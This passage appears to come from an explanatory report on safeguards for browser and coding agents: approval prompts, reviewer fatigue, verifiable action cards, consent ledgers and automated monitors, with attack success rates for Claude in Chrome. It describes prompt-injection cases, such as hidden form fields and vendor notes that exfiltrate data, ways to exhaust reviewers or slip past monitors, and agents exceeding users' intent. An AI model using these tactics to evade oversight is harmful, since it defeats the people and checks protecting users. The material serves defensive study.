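| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

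Asking the reviewer about low-scoring actions uses up attention and seldom catches anything. An attacker can exploit this by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests and the agent asks about 88% of routine actions, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. If the agent asks about only 26% of routine actions, the attack doesn't work until there are about 100 of them. A malicious website could try something similar by splitting a simple form into many steps that each need approval.

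These simulations involved no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the safest setting falls below full escalation because of how he assumed the reviewer tires. Turan also measured how much reviewers agree about which actions are risky, but those reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person.

The formula doesn't allow for recovery, so a reviewer would be as tired after a break as before it. It also implies that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. They got worse as requests accumulated, which supports the direction of Turan's result but doesn't show what share of actions the agent should ask about.

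Asking the reviewer about fewer actions is safer only if the software can choose the right ones. Turan's software could flag every dangerous action only by flagging practically every safe one too.

### Prompts that describe the real action

A confirmation prompt can mislead even a careful reader. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator encountered a prompt injection in an inbox and asked the user before acting on it. But it described the email as coming from the user and the linked survey as something the user had requested, presumably repeating the attacker's story. Users who remembered sending no such email could have refused, but only if they noticed that the description was false.

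*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that doesn't rely on the agent's account or a page's labels. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but its hidden fields would send 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary prompt might copy the label and ask whether to save the draft.

Just before the agent clicks, the researchers' software reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form. It marks the action as risky if an outside recipient or an amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction, or if the user never asked the agent to submit anything. A confirmation card shows the true details in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't change them, with "Deny" preselected. After the user approves, the software reads the form again and cancels the action if any important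 detail has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested this with several language models on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no prompt, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The card had little effect on legitimate tasks, and agents completed 78% of them with it and 80% with no prompt.

However, the study used a script in place of human users. With the ordinary prompt, the script refused only if the description contained an alarming word, such as "transfer" or "delete", that wasn't in the task. With the card, it refused every action marked as risky. The 0% result therefore shows that the software flagged or cancelled every attack that reached it, and a program that refused flagged actions without asking anyone would have produced the same result. The study can't show how many people would read the card and refuse.

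The legitimate tasks were also easy for the rules. Either the user had supplied the recipient and amount, or the agent was submitting an ordinary form to the same site. But someone who asks an agent to reply to this week's meeting requests doesn't name the recipients, so the published rules would treat a reply to any outside address as risky. A user who saw that warning on every harmless reply would soon ignore it. The card also doesn't prevent an agent from leaking information by opening a link, because that involves no submission.

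### Prompts that explain the consequence

Even an accurate description of the next action may leave out what makes it harmful. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

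The Cumulative Consent Ledger is a prompt that quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons explains what the file was made from, and the user can open the recorded steps that support it. The user then decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other prompts with 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

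| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with the extra information. Arranging it in the ledger may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

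The ledger took about twice as long as the short description, and people found it considerably more demanding. At 20 requests a day, the ledger would add nearly six minutes. A user in a hurry might stop reading it, especially if almost every request was safe.

Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, but their study didn't test this. Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who each encountered only one dangerous command. Rarity may explain part of that gap, but the requests also differed.

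The software behind the ledger can block violations without a person. In tests with two agents, each attacked in 120 runs, blocking reduced the number of runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also prevented each agent from finishing four of 120 harmless tasks. But in these tests the software had a full record of which files the agent had used to make others. A full record may not be available when a browser agent works across other companies' websites. With an incomplete record, completion of harmless tasks fell to about 77%.

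### Checks that run without the user

An automated check can inspect what the agent reads or is about to do, and stop the agent before harm occurs. Operator's injection monitor paused the agent when it flagged a possible attack. In OpenAI's test, the monitor missed one attack and wrongly flagged about one harmless screen in 300.

Even at those rates, most alarms could be false if attacks are rare. If one screen in 100,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise more than 330 false alarms for every true one, so about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI reported that 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct in its test, where attacks were far more common. At 30 screens per task, about one harmless task in ten would stop for a false alarm, and users would learn to expect alarms to be false.

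Anthropic uses two kinds of check in Claude in Chrome, one for incoming content and another for each action. It has published more detail about similar checks in Claude Code, where software scans incoming material and adds a warning for the agent if something resembles an attack. A separate model reviews potentially harmful actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Text on a hostile page therefore can't reach the reviewing model directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

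The reviewer first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, this stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second review cut that to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. When the reviewer missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission.

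Automated checks don't tire or get distracted, because they apply the same model to the hundredth action as to the first and have no other work to do. In the experiment with paid testers, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check blocked stayed flat however long the session lasted. A check also doesn't become less likely to raise an alarm after months without an attack, unless its developer changes it.

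Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This difference supports the experiment's findings, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

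### Attack tests on Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's published attack success rates for its browser extension have fallen substantially since 2025. In August of that year, Anthropic tested the pilot version with 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In response to the pilot, Willison (2025) objected to expecting ordinary users to make good decisions about such risks.

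Anthropic later tested newer safeguards against a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment. According to Anthropic, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards, and 1.4% with the newer ones. This test and the 2025 one used different attacks, so the rates don't form a single trend.

The newest reported attack success rates are close to zero. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the company's original evaluation succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the automated checks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's safety document for the model. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would be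 compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Outside testers obtained similar results. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded against the same three models when automated checks were on. Without the checks, the average success rate was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the results don't measure Claude in Chrome as a product.

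Someone attacking a browser agent can keep trying, so a low success rate for a single attempt may understate the danger. In one test of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 did much better on a different test by the security firm Gray Swan, where the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts.

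Automated checks can also miss kinds of attack that their developers haven't seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested this on Claude Code's check. Anthropic strengthened the check against some of Apollo's attacks, and Apollo then tried others it had kept secret. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

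An attacker who finds a remaining weakness in a check may be able to use it against everyone who relies on that check. People are less reliable, but an email that gets past one person may not get past another.

### What is left for the person

A good automated check leaves fewer harmful actions for the user to find. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check stops 89% of those, a user watching the rest will see one harmful action in about 9,000. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the user will miss a larger share of these than they would without the check. The remaining harmful actions are also the ones the software misclassified as safe.

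The user's job becomes easier if the agent asks only about actions that the check flags. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. The check flags nine of them and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 40 ordinary actions. The user gets about 49 requests and should refuse nearly one in five. The tenth harmful action goes ahead without the user being asked. These rates come from tests of different things, so the example shows only how an automated check can make harmful actions more common among those the user reviews.

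Hossain and colleagues suggest involving people when the software lacks enough evidence to decide, and telling them what is missing. For example, a user may know that a client has just changed address even though nothing on the page confirms it.

The three kinds of safeguard make different demands and fail in different ways.

| | Watching | Approving | Automated checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has to do | Follow the agent throughout | Judge an action when asked | Choose settings and deal with some alarms |
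| What happens if the user does nothing | The agent continues while the presence check passes | The action waits | The agent continues unless the check stops it |
| How it misses harm | The user isn't attending, doesn't recognise the problem or reacts too late | The agent doesn't ask, or the user approves a harmful action | The attack is new, or the action seems authorised |
| Effect of a long session | Detection tends to fall | Scrutiny tends to fall as requests accumulate | No decline in Anthropic's test |
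| Main cost | The user's time for the whole job | Interruptions | Harmless actions blocked, and more data for the developer's software to process |

Automated checking also reduces privacy. Anthropic's check in Claude in Chrome can use the latest screenshot of a page, and the company can keep a copy in its record of the check. Someone who avoids an eye-tracking camera may still be sharing images of what they read, such as a bank statement.

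Users can also limit what the agent can reach. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to bank, health or government accounts, and advises against using the extension to manage money or medical information. The user sets up the profile once, before the work starts, and it protects those accounts however tired the user gets. It doesn't help with tasks that need those accounts, including most of the ones OpenAI wanted a person to watch.
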